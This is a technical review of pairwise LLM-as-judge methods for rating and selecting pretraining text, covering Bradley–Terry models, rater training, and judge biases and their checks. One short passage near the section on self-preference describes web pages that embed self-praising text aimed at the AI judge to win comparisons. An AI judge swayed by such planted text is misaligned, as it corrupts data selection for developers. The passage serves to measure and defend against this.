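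These results concern models, and a single anchor is probably riskier for texts. A model answers 750 different prompts, so the quirks of any one answer average out. An anchor text has one subject and one tone, so if the judge dislikes hesitant prose, every confident page in the collection will score too high against a hesitant anchor. A single anchor also separates texts only over a narrow range. With 20 answers per pair, the most lopsided result short of unanimity is 19 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9, and texts further above the anchor than that tend to be indistinguishable. Using a few anchors at different points on the scale would reduce this problem.

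### Choosing pairs as the results come in

Adaptive designs use the results so far to decide which pair to compare next. One rule is to pick the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict, but that outcome may matter little for the ranking as a whole. Jayasinghe and colleagues therefore also tried rules that estimate how much each possible next comparison would improve the ranking.

In their simulations, the simple rule recovered the true order best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, picking the pair expected to spread the scores furthest apart relative to their uncertainty worked better. Replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses, to represent careless answers, made little difference at moderate noise. But coin tosses are the easiest kind of error to handle, because they don't favour any text.

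*From 'May' to 'Is'* uses a simpler scheme that suits a judge that answers questions in bulk. A first pass of comparisons produces a rough ranking, a second pass compares texts that are close in rank, and the final fit uses the comparisons from both. A developer who only needs a cutoff could limit the second pass to texts near it.

Adaptive pairing has two drawbacks. Bramley and Wheadon showed that it can make even random data look reliable, so any estimate of reliability should come from a separate set of randomly chosen pairs. It also uses most of the comparisons on close pairs, where tone and other irrelevant features most easily sway language-model judges. The formula for information treats the judge's errors on an even match as random. If those errors depend on tone, the extra comparisons will give a more precise measure of tone, not of quality.

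### Weighting several judges

Using several judges should reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* takes a majority vote among three language-model labels for each pair and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the winners. A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, although judges are rarely equally good.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$ inside the model:

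$$p(i \text{ beats } j \text{ according to } k) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

When two items' scores differ by 1 point, a judge with a weight of 2 picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and a judge with a weight of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A judge with a weight near 0 picks almost at random. The fit estimates the weights and scores together from the comparisons alone, so it needs no human labels.

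Pooling verdicts from unequal judges as if the judges were equal distorts the scores. If the two judges above contribute equally, their combined verdicts make a true gap of 2 look only 1.6 times as large as a true gap of 1. More data doesn't correct the distortion. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the equal-weight model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as comparisons were added, because the intervals shrank around the wrong values. The weighted model's intervals still contained the true scores close to 95% of the time.

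A judge's weight measures how sharply its verdicts follow the ranking that emerges from all the judges together, and Xu and colleagues warn that this does not show whether the judge is correct. If three judges favour academic prose and a fourth ignores it and looks at the explanations, the fit will give the fourth a low weight. This is a real danger with language models, because they learn from similar data and may well share biases.

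### From a sample to a whole corpus

None of these designs scales to a pretraining corpus. The corpus that Wettig and colleagues scored contains 254 million segments of 1,024 tokens. Comparing each segment ten times would require about 1.3 billion pairs, which would cost about $3.6 million per criterion at the price they paid for judgements. A fitted score also applies only to the text it was fitted for, so every new page would need its own comparisons.

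The solution is to replace the list of scores with a rater model. Its score for a text $t$ is $s_\theta(t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the rater's adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them so that differences between scores predict the judge's answers. If $p$ is the share of answers that favoured text B over text A, the loss for that pair is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\,p \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(B) - s_\theta(A)\big) - (1-p) \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(A) - s_\theta(B)\big).$$

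If the judge chose B in 16 of 20 answers, $p$ is 0.8. A rater that scores the texts equally has a loss of 0.69. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 when B's score is 1.39 higher than A's, which corresponds to an 80% chance that B wins. If A's score is higher by that much instead, the loss is 1.33. The likelihood is the same as in the worked example, except that the scores now come from a neural network.

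That change lets a developer compare each text only once. The pairs that Wettig and colleagues used share no documents, so scores fitted text by text would be useless. Because the rater has no separate number for each document, it has to find features that predict the winner across all the pairs, such as worked examples or a step-by-step explanation. Those features make it possible to compare texts that were never paired. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) also trains directly on outcomes, rather than fitting scores first and teaching a network to imitate them, because scores based on few comparisons are unreliable and may not exist.

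*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that learned scores can be compared across different kinds of items only if similar training comparisons connect those kinds. Wettig and colleagues drew 200,000 of their pairs at random from the whole corpus, which connects the different kinds of text. They also drew 10,000 pairs within each of five specialist sources: Wikipedia, books, StackExchange, GitHub and arXiv.

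Content filters blocked some queries to GPT-3.5-turbo, leaving 245,657 labelled pairs. Wettig and colleagues needed repeated answers because they had no access to the model's probabilities for A and B. A share based on 20 answers is rather rough, with a standard error of 0.11 when the judge is evenly split.

Developers can avoid this if the judge's probabilities are available. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) takes the probabilities of "A" and "B" from a single query to GPT-4.1-mini. In a check on 500 samples, the results differed from a repeated-sampling estimate by less than 0.03 on average, with a twentieth of the queries. The paper still uses both orders, because the order of the texts can bias even a precisely measured probability.

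Wettig and colleagues built their rater from Sheared-Llama, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. They added four small output layers, one per criterion, so the rater produces all four scores in one pass over a text. A rater trained from random weights did much worse, so the rater evidently relies on what Sheared-Llama had already learned. It scores the judge's preferred text higher in over 93% of the held-out pairs on which the judge was confident. Because they had trained it only on short excerpts, they scored longer documents by averaging the scores of segments of up to 512 tokens. Scoring the corpus took 520 hours of GPU time.

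Unlike the judge that trained it, a rater sees one text at a time, so it cannot favour the text shown first, and its scores cannot form a cycle. It can still learn any other bias in the judge's answers, and will then apply that bias to the whole corpus.

About 200,000 pairs seem to be enough to train a 1.3-billion-parameter rater. Garrod and colleagues trained the same model on different amounts of data and measured its loss on unseen pairs. The loss fell from 0.307 with 20,000 pairs to 0.264 with 100,000 and 0.245 with 200,000, but doubling the data to 400,000 pairs lowered it only to 0.244. This loss measures how closely the rater reproduces its judge's choices, including the wrong ones, so training on more pairs doesn't correct the judge's errors.

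### Dropping the uncertain pairs

Wettig and colleagues did not train on every pair they had paid for. They calculated a confidence margin for each,

$$|2p - 1|,$$

which is 0 when the answers split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. They kept only pairs with a margin of at least 50%, which means that at least 15 of the 20 answers agreed. The table gives the share of pairs that fell below the cutoff.

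| Source of the pair | Writing style | Facts and trivia | Educational value | Required expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 23% | 29% | 26% | 23% |
| Wikipedia | 30% | 37% | 27% | 29% |
| Books | 30% | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| StackExchange | 52% | 56% | 33% | 34% |
| GitHub | 73% | 72% | 30% | 38% |
| arXiv | 52% | 52% | 40% | 46% |
| All pairs | 28% | 33% | 29% | 25% |

They argue that unconfident answers contain little signal about quality and may just reflect position bias. The cutoff removes pairs where the judge always picks the first text, because its answers split 10 to 10 once both orders are counted, for a margin of 0. It also removes most pairs where the judge is equally likely to pick either text. If its answers are independent, such a pair passes about 4% of the time.

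The cutoff has drawbacks too. The loss function can already handle uncertainty, since a pair with $p = 0.6$ is best fitted by a small gap between the scores. Dropping such pairs removes most of the close pairs, so the rater is trained on few examples of texts that are about equally good and will probably exaggerate small differences. The cutoff also affects some sources more than others. Only 2,802 pairs of GitHub files remained for training the rater on style in code, compared with 95,739 pairs of web pages, so its style scores for code depend largely on what it learned from prose.

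A high margin doesn't mean that the judge is right, because a pair that it consistently misreads will also pass.

### Four raters and eighteen languages

*MuRating* uses the same loss but gets its labels by combining four judgements of each pair of English texts. GPT-4o compares the two texts using the educational-value prompt from Wettig and colleagues, in both orders and with 20 answers. The other three methods score each text separately. AskLLM rates its usefulness for pretraining. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, trained on labels from a Llama model, rates its educational content. The DCLM classifier rates how closely it resembles a set of trusted examples.

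*MuRating* merges its four sources by turning each pair of single-text scores into a vote for the higher-scoring text, discarding near-ties as ambiguous. The label $p$ is the share of votes for a text. If each source casts one whole vote, a 3–1 split gives a margin of exactly 50%, which just passes the cutoff that *MuRating* also adopts, while a 2–2 split fails. The three sources that grade texts alone can therefore outvote the only one that compares them. Good results from this rater support combining several opinions and training on pairs, but they provide little evidence about whether a judge should compare texts or grade them.

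The votes also count equally, regardless of how reliable each source is. At least two of the four sources look for educational content, so they may well make the same mistakes, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the sources make.

*MuRating* then extends the labels from English to 17 other languages. GPT-4o translates both texts of a pair, and the translated pair keeps the English label. This produces 150,000 pairs with both texts in the same language and another 150,000 with texts in different languages. The mixed pairs put all the languages on one scale. Without them, all the Thai scores could shift relative to the Spanish scores and the loss would hardly change.

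A further 75,000 pairs consist of one text in two languages, which should receive equal scores. For a text $t$ and its translation $t'$, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{parallel}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(t) - s_\theta(t')\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(t') - s_\theta(t)\big),$$

which is smallest when the two scores are the same. The full loss is the ordinary pairwise loss plus half of this one. These pairs are exempt from the confidence cutoff, since a tie is the whole point of them. On 10,000 documents in parallel translation, a rater trained with the mixed and parallel pairs gave more consistent scores across languages than one trained without them.

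Translation cost $18,720, nearly twice as much as GPT-4o's judgements. A cheaper translator might have been enough. When *MuRating* repeated the process with translations by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, the new rater's scores correlated with the original's at about 0.98 in each language reported.

The high correlation shows that the labels still hold after a mediocre translation, but not that they suit pages originally written in Thai or Arabic. Every non-English text in the training set was translated from an English web page and has that page's subject and conventions, so the rater has to extrapolate to writing that has no English original.

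## Errors and biases in the judgements

Collecting more comparisons corrects some of a judge's errors and leaves others as large as they were. The Bradley–Terry model shows which are which. Suppose that text $A$ has true quality $s_A$ on the chosen criterion, and that the judge also gives it undeserved credit $b_A$ for something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. Let $v$ be the advantage that the first text gets from its position. If $A$ comes first, the log-odds that it wins (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are

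$$\ell_{AB} = (s_A + b_A) - (s_B + b_B) + v.$$

Individual answers vary at random around the probability this implies, and repeating the question averages out that variation. Showing $B$ first changes $v$ to $-v$, so a developer can cancel it by asking in both orders. But neither repeating the question nor swapping the order changes $b_A$ or $b_B$. As the number of answers grows, the fitted score for each text approaches $s + b$. The scores will also fit the answers very well, so a judge that strongly favours confident prose can pass every consistency test.

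### Random variation

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured random variation by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. Each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the pairs, but on 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 verdicts, on average, to match the majority of all 50 95% of the time, and 15 on the least stable pairs.

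A web corpus probably needs fewer repeats, because these answers were deliberately close in quality. The figures also overstate pure randomness, because the order of the answers changed at random between trials, so some of the variation must come from position.

Developers can remove most of the randomness by making the judge always give its most probable answer. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, did this with four small open models. No verdict changed when they repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, but between 19 and 47 changed, depending on the model, when they swapped the two answers. A judge that gives the same verdict every time may therefore still be choosing by position. Using only the most probable answer also hides how strong the judge's preference is, because a 51% preference for a text produces the same verdict as a 99% preference.

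A verdict can depend on the prompt's wording, and repeating one prompt doesn't measure how much. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Spreading the repeated queries over several wordings would average out some of this effect without adding queries.

### Position bias

The standard test for position bias is to swap the two texts and ask again. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports flip rates on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges. The rate was 0.32 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and between 0.12 and 0.15 for four stronger models in the MiniMax M2 series. Across all eight judges tested, the more accurate ones flipped less, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate.

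A flip rate describes a judge on a particular set of pairs. Shaik and colleagues used the same prompt on JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference answers, and on MT-Bench, and the rates differed a lot:

| Judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Some judges are less consistent than random guessing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. A judge answering at random would be inconsistent on half the pairs, or on two thirds if it could also declare ties. At 76%, many of the verdicts must depend on the order in which the two items are presented.

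The flip rate doesn't show which position a judge favours. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the direction and strength of position bias in three models that compared summaries in both orders. All three favoured the second summary, by about 0.2 in log-odds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A bias of 4.7 means that, when two texts are equally good and the judge picks a winner, it picks the second 99% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, which won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. Developers therefore have to measure a model's position bias with their own prompt and texts instead of relying on a published figure.

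Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results corrects which text is preferred, but not how strongly. Suppose one text is better by 1 in log-odds, and position bias adds 2 in favour of whichever text comes first. When the better text comes first, its log-odds are 3 and it wins 95% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are −1 and it wins 27% of the time. The average is 61%, whereas an unbiased judge would choose the better text 73% of the time.

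The average always favours the better text. For a gap $g$ and a push $v$, it exceeds one half when

$$\sigma(g+v) > 1 - \sigma(g-v) = \sigma(v-g),$$

which is true whenever $g$ is positive. But an average of 61% corresponds to a gap of only 0.45, so the two texts look less than half as far apart as they are.

This shrinkage matters for developers who drop uncertain pairs, as Wettig and colleagues did when they required a confidence margin of at least 50%. With an unbiased judge, a pair reaches that margin if the true gap is about 1.1. With a push of 2 the gap has to be about 2.1, and with a push of 4.7, about 4.7. Developers who use a strongly biased judge therefore discard most of its judgements on close pairs, even though its averaged verdicts favour the correct text.

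Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the shrinkage. In the example, the average of 3 and −1 is 1, the true gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works whenever the push is the same in both orders, and that one order alone cannot separate preference from position. For example, log-odds of 3 could come from a gap of 3 and no push, or from a gap of −1 and a push of 4.

The correction requires the judge's probabilities, and counting repeated answers is a poor way to estimate them. With ten answers per order, the better text in the example would win all ten in the favourable order 62% of the time, making the estimated log-odds infinite. A developer who has only counts can estimate a single order effect for the whole dataset, as is done for home advantage in sport, but this assumes that the effect is the same for every pair.

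Reported probabilities can also be too extreme. When Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had models compare political parties in *JEV versus LLMs*, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, against 16% for Qwen3.8-27B. Extreme values dominate an average of log-odds, so it is worth checking how often a judge is right when its probabilities are near 0 or 1.

Asking about each pair only once, in random order, takes less compute. The position bias then acts as noise, which a rater model trained on many pairs can average over. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) recommends random shuffling when the only aim is a better correlation with human ratings. It studies judges that grade with a rubric and shows that the order of the criteria can affect grades enough to change which response ranks first, so grading texts one at a time doesn't always avoid position bias.

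Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from a single query, using the model's internal activations just before it gave its verdict. On JudgeBench, their predictor ranked a flipping pair above a stable one 62% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use this to run the second query only on pairs likely to flip, though they didn't test how much this would save. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

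Asking a judge to compare each pair in both orders identifies verdicts that depend on the order, but many consistent verdicts are still wrong. On the JudgeBench pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the four judges agreed with the reference answer only 60% to 69% of the time. On the pairs where it flipped, they agreed 47% to 51% of the time, which is nearly inevitable because a flipped verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other.

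### Cycles

A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random variation alone produces some of these cycles. When a judge compares each pair of three texts once, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a judge that chooses at random between equally good texts produces a cycle 25% of the time. Even if the texts have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.97, 0 and −0.97, a judge that follows the model exactly produces a cycle 13% of the time.

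Cycles are therefore expected among close texts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the criterion was coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. When one judge assessed fluency, two thirds of the documents did. At worst, Mistral-Small-3.1 produced cycles in 30.4% of the triples for one document, more than coin tosses would on average. A judge with a low overall cycle rate can therefore still be unable to rank a few groups of texts.

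The rate of cycles also differs between judges on the same material. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of its tests with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5.

Counting cycles is easy once a judge has compared every pair in a small set. If text $i$ won $w_i$ of its comparisons among $n$ texts, the number of cycles is

$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

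The first term counts all triples. The second counts the triples in which one text beat both others, which are exactly the triples without a cycle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend counting cycles as a check that needs no correct answers. Cycles can't be counted in the comparisons that Wettig and colleagues collected, because each document appeared in only one pair. Comparing every pair in a separate set of 50 texts would take 1,225 comparisons and provide 19,600 triples.

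Judging each pair repeatedly in both orders will remove the cycles caused by noise or position. Any cycles that persist suggest that the judge weighs different features in different pairs, for example style in one and factual content in another. Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible until no cycles remained. This brought one judge's ranking closer to the human one, moved another's further away and left two unchanged.

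A judge that produces few cycles can still rank poorly. Mistral-Small-3.1 produced cycles in only 4.1% of triples when judging coherence, but its ranking of the eight summarisation systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.07 with the human ranking, which means it put about 15 of 28 pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Pokharel and colleagues also distinguish consistency within a run from stability between runs, because a judge could invent a new random ranking for each run and never contradict itself within one. In their tests on prioritising homeless households and emergency patients, a Llama model was the most consistent within runs and a Qwen model the most stable between them. Neither check can detect a judge that is biased in the same way every time.

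### Length and tone

Language-model judges often prefer the longer text even when it isn't better. To test for this bias, Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of innocuous padding to texts in LLMBar and checked whether the verdicts changed. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so the better judges were roughly three quarters less biased but still favoured longer texts.

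Developers can avoid most of the problem for web pages by cutting both texts to the same number of tokens, as Wettig and colleagues did. That doesn't work for preference pairs, because the judge is supposed to assess the whole answer.

A developer could correct for length by adding a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model, like the term for position, and Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension of this type. The correction is risky because a longer explanation may win because it explains more, and the term would remove that deserved advantage along with the bias. Swapping two texts changes only their positions, so any effect of the swap is bias, but comparing naturally long and short texts does not isolate length in this way. The padding test does, but only for the kind of padding used.

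Tone is harder to control than length, because cutting texts to equal length doesn't change their tone. Developers can detect its influence by rewriting texts in a different tone, as Tripathi and colleagues did. They can reduce it by grading each text separately instead of comparing pairs, though this produces more ties. Rewriting every text in a neutral tone before judging it would be expensive and might change its content, so scores for a web corpus will almost certainly still reflect some preference for polished prose.

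### Language

A judge may assess text in some languages badly, and it may also prefer one language to another. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separated these errors using multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer. Because the right answer was known, a preference for English could not be mistaken for a judgement of quality.

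When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance. The gap between English and other languages was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. This is a concern for data selection because a corpus in another language can add material that an English one lacks, such as pages about local history or customs.

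Zhou and colleagues tested judges on pairs with one answer in English and one in another language. A judge favours English if it is more accurate when the right answer is the English one. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question. Averaging over both orders of the answers ruled out position bias for every judge except GPT-5.1, which was tested in only one order.

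Familiarity partly explains the judges' preference for English. Judges tended to prefer answers with low perplexity, and English text is usually easier for them to predict. But the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the preference for English remained when the difference in perplexity was held constant.

Wettig and colleagues told the judge to ignore language, but this is weak protection against a preference for some languages over others. Comparing only texts in the same language removes the direct preference, but the judge is still inaccurate in languages where its proficiency is poor. *MuRating* avoids this inaccuracy by judging pairs in English and copying the judgements to their translations.

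### Topic and type of text

Judges can mistake the subject of a text for its quality. For example, Wettig and colleagues found high scores for pages about schools and universities. A prospectus shares much of its vocabulary with a lesson, so a judge or rater that relies on vocabulary will overrate the prospectus. Wettig and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge might solve this, but they didn't test either. A developer could test them by pairing prospectuses with lessons on the subjects they advertise and checking how often the judge prefers the lesson.

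General criteria for prose suit code poorly. Wettig and colleagues inspected code files from GitHub and found that files with comments and documentation scored higher for writing style and for facts. In their sample, the file at the 95th percentile for educational value was a page of Spanish text explaining how to manipulate strings in Ruby. These scores are reasonable if the aim is to find explanations. But the criteria don't assess whether a program is correct or well designed, so terse, reliable code may score below a heavily commented beginner's exercise.

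The judge's low confidence on code was a warning sign, and reading texts from the top and bottom of the scale can also reveal the problem. Wettig and colleagues limited the damage by keeping the original proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources when they selected data, so they ranked code only against other code. This preserves the amount of code but doesn't improve the ranking within it. A criterion written for programs would address the cause.

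### Whose pages the scores keep

Wettig and colleagues also checked which people and places their scores favoured. They used AboutMe, a collection of 10 million web pages labelled by topic, region and the author's social role. For each criterion, they selected 10% of the pages. A group with average scores should keep about 10% of its pages.

They sampled pages at random with odds that rose gently with the score, and separately took only the highest-scoring pages. The table shows the percentage of pages kept for some of the most affected groups.

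| Group | Criterion | Sampling | Top scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral fellows | Required expertise | 22 | 66 |
| People who call themselves "momma" | Required expertise | 6 | 1 |
| Classroom teachers | Educational value | 17 | 45 |
| Bands | Educational value | 6 | 1 |
| Art and galleries | Writing style | 14 | 31 |
| Online stores | Writing style | 7 | 2 |
| Southern Europe | Writing style | 12 | 20 |
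| Southern Asia | Writing style | 8 | 5 |

Taking only the top scores made the skew much worse, because a strict cutoff can turn moderate differences in score between groups into very large differences in the share of pages kept. Suppose 10% of all pages are kept, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one group's average is 1 point above the rest. Wettig and colleagues sampled each page with a probability proportional to $e^{s/2}$, where $s$ is its score. This raises the group's chances by a factor of about $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, so about 16% of its pages would be kept. With a cutoff, only pages scoring above 1.28 are kept, which includes 39% of the group's pages. For a group whose average is 1 point below the rest, 6% of pages would be kept under sampling and 1% under the cutoff.

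Not all of these differences are errors. Pages by postdoctoral fellows probably require more expertise than pages by parents, and Wettig and colleagues note that the most favoured groups generally match the criterion. The audit can't separate a correct judgement about content from a prejudice about who wrote it. That would require comparing pages with similar content by different kinds of author, or judging the same page again after changing the details about its author.

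The skew is a problem even where the judgements are right. The criteria for facts and expertise suppressed pages linked to conventionally female roles, such as beauticians and quilters, so the training data will contain less of what those people write about. Wettig and colleagues found their sampling slightly more balanced than earlier filters, and they recommend manual curation for some topics and languages. Setting a minimum share for each topic would also help, but someone would have to decide the right shares.

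### Text by or for a language model

Judges may favour text they wrote themselves. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found this self-preference, and a later study suggesting that it is part of a wider preference for low-perplexity text. If so, a judge will also favour text by closely related models and predictable human prose. However, Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity explained only part of the preference for English, so it may not be the whole explanation.

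Self-preference matters most for preference pairs, where models usually write both answers. It can also affect judgements of web pages, since many now contain generated text. To detect it, a developer can have judges from different families assess the same answers and check whether each rates its own family's answers higher than the other judges do. Excluding answers from the judge's own family removes the direct form of the bias. The judge may still favour answers from other families that share its style, which can happen when models learn from one another's output.

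A page can also contain text aimed at the judge, such as a sentence declaring that it is the more educational option. The prompt that Wettig and colleagues used lists several things to ignore, but instructions inside the texts are not among them. Adding such a sentence to weak pages and counting how often they then win would measure the risk. Developers can remove crude attempts before judging, but a filter would probably miss mere self-praise because it looks much like ordinary advertising.

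### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote of several judges works well against all of these biases if the judges make mistakes independently. Five such judges, each right on 70% of pairs, would together be right on 84%.

Yang and colleagues tested this by taking repeated votes from the same judge and measuring the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On LLMBar, $\rho$ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Predictions of the majority vote's accuracy were typically off by 8 percentage points under the assumption of independence, and by less than 1 point with a formula that included $\rho$. According to that formula, taking the majority of five votes with an error correlation of 0.7 would raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to only 71%.

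The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Because it was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. Its accuracy barely changed because the votes were nearly identical.

Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Debate between judges added little when one judge was already strong. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached an accuracy of 0.897 on LLMBar, while GLM-5.1 alone reached 0.900.

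A panel of judges does not reliably cancel position bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different judges' biases offset each other, but all three judges they measured favoured the second position, so pooling their verdicts from a single order would have preserved the bias. Asking each judge to compare each pair in both orders removes it.

Weighting the judges helps when some are less reliable than others. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates the reliability of each judge's comparisons, much as Xu and colleagues do, instead of counting all votes equally. But such weights can't reveal a mistake that most of the judges share. Developers can get more from a panel by choosing judges whose errors differ. To find out whether the errors differ, they have to compare the verdicts with labels that don't come from the judges.

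## Checking the annotations

Labels that don't come from a judge have to come from people, whose time is expensive, so it makes sense to begin with checks that need little of it. A prompt that fails those checks isn't worth a larger audit.

### Clear-cut pairs

A developer can start with pairs whose answer nobody would dispute, such as a textbook chapter and a page of spam. A poor result on these pairs usually means that the prompt is ambiguous, the judge is too weak or the code has mixed up A and B. The test takes little work, because a few texts make many pairs.

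A good result is much less informative. The 92% to 98% agreement that Wettig and colleagues found on such pairs doesn't measure the overall accuracy of their labels, because those were all far pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge that is right 98% of the time about texts 4 points apart is right 73% of the time at 1 point and 62% at half a point. Each criterion's 1,600 pairs also reuse the same 80 documents, so the agreement figure is less precise than it would be with 1,600 independent pairs. One document that the judge always misreads affects 40 pairs and lowers agreement by 2.5 percentage points.

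Clear-cut pairs are more useful when they target a suspected bias. For example, a few dozen pairs that each match confident nonsense with a hesitant but correct explanation will reveal whether a judge tends to pick the nonsense.

### Swapping the order

Asking the judge about the same pairs in both orders requires no human labels, but it is hard to know how many changed answers, or flips, are too many. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that a judge's overall flip rate is a poor indicator of how well it ranks texts.

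Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If the better text leads by $\Delta$, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

$$\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta.$$

A flip is hardly evidence of an error when $\Delta$ is close to 0, because the two verdicts are almost equally likely. When $\Delta$ is 4, the better text should win 98% of the time, so a flip suggests that the judge made an error.

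Mistakes about close pairs also have little effect on a ranking. If 200 texts are in perfect order, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's correlation with the original ranking, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, by 0.0000015. Swapping two texts that are 100 places apart lowers it by 0.015, ten thousand times as much.

Brocai and Becker first tested the argument on simulated judges. Each judge agreed with simulated people on exactly 60% of pairs, but the judges differed in which pairs they got wrong. The more their errors were concentrated on far pairs, the worse the resulting ranking.

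They then tested six real judges on two collections of 200 texts. One contained excerpts from school texts, which teachers had compared for how easily students would understand them. The other contained tenth-grade essays with human grades from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a flipped verdict counted as a tie. In the table, close pairs are the quarter with the smallest difference in human scores, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

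| Texts | Judge | Same verdict, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School texts | GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| School texts | GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| School texts | Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| School texts | Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| School texts | Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
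| School texts | Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Essays | GPT-5.4-nano | 79% | 74% | 85% | 0.68 |
| Essays | GPT-5.4-mini | 73% | 62% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Essays | Ministral-3-3B | 78% | 65% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Essays | Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 77% | 94% | 0.69 |
| Essays | Gemma-3-4B | 34% | 19% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Essays | Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 78% | 95% | 0.74 |

Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the school-text pairs. On almost all the others, it chose whichever text came first. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano gave the same verdict in both orders on 78% of pairs, but its ranking was not significantly better. This is possible because Gemma's flipped verdicts became ties and cancelled out, while its stable verdicts covered nearly half of the far pairs and must have been mostly right. Conversely, GPT-5.4-mini was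 about as consistent as GPT-5.4-nano on these texts but ranked them much better.

The direction of the position bias also changed between the two collections. When GPT-5.4-mini's choice changed after the two texts were swapped, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts and the second text 97% of the time on the essays. This is another reason for developers to measure the bias on their own texts.

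Across the twelve rows, consistency on far pairs best predicted ranking accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on close pairs. Only the correlation for far pairs was statistically significant.

The study is small, however. The twelve data points come from six judges used twice, so they aren't fully independent. Even if they were, a correlation of 0.56 from twelve points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.86. The study is therefore decent evidence that far-pair consistency matters, but only weak evidence that overall consistency doesn't. The four open models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and both collections come from education. Stronger judges may get nearly every far pair right, in which case only closer pairs could tell them apart.

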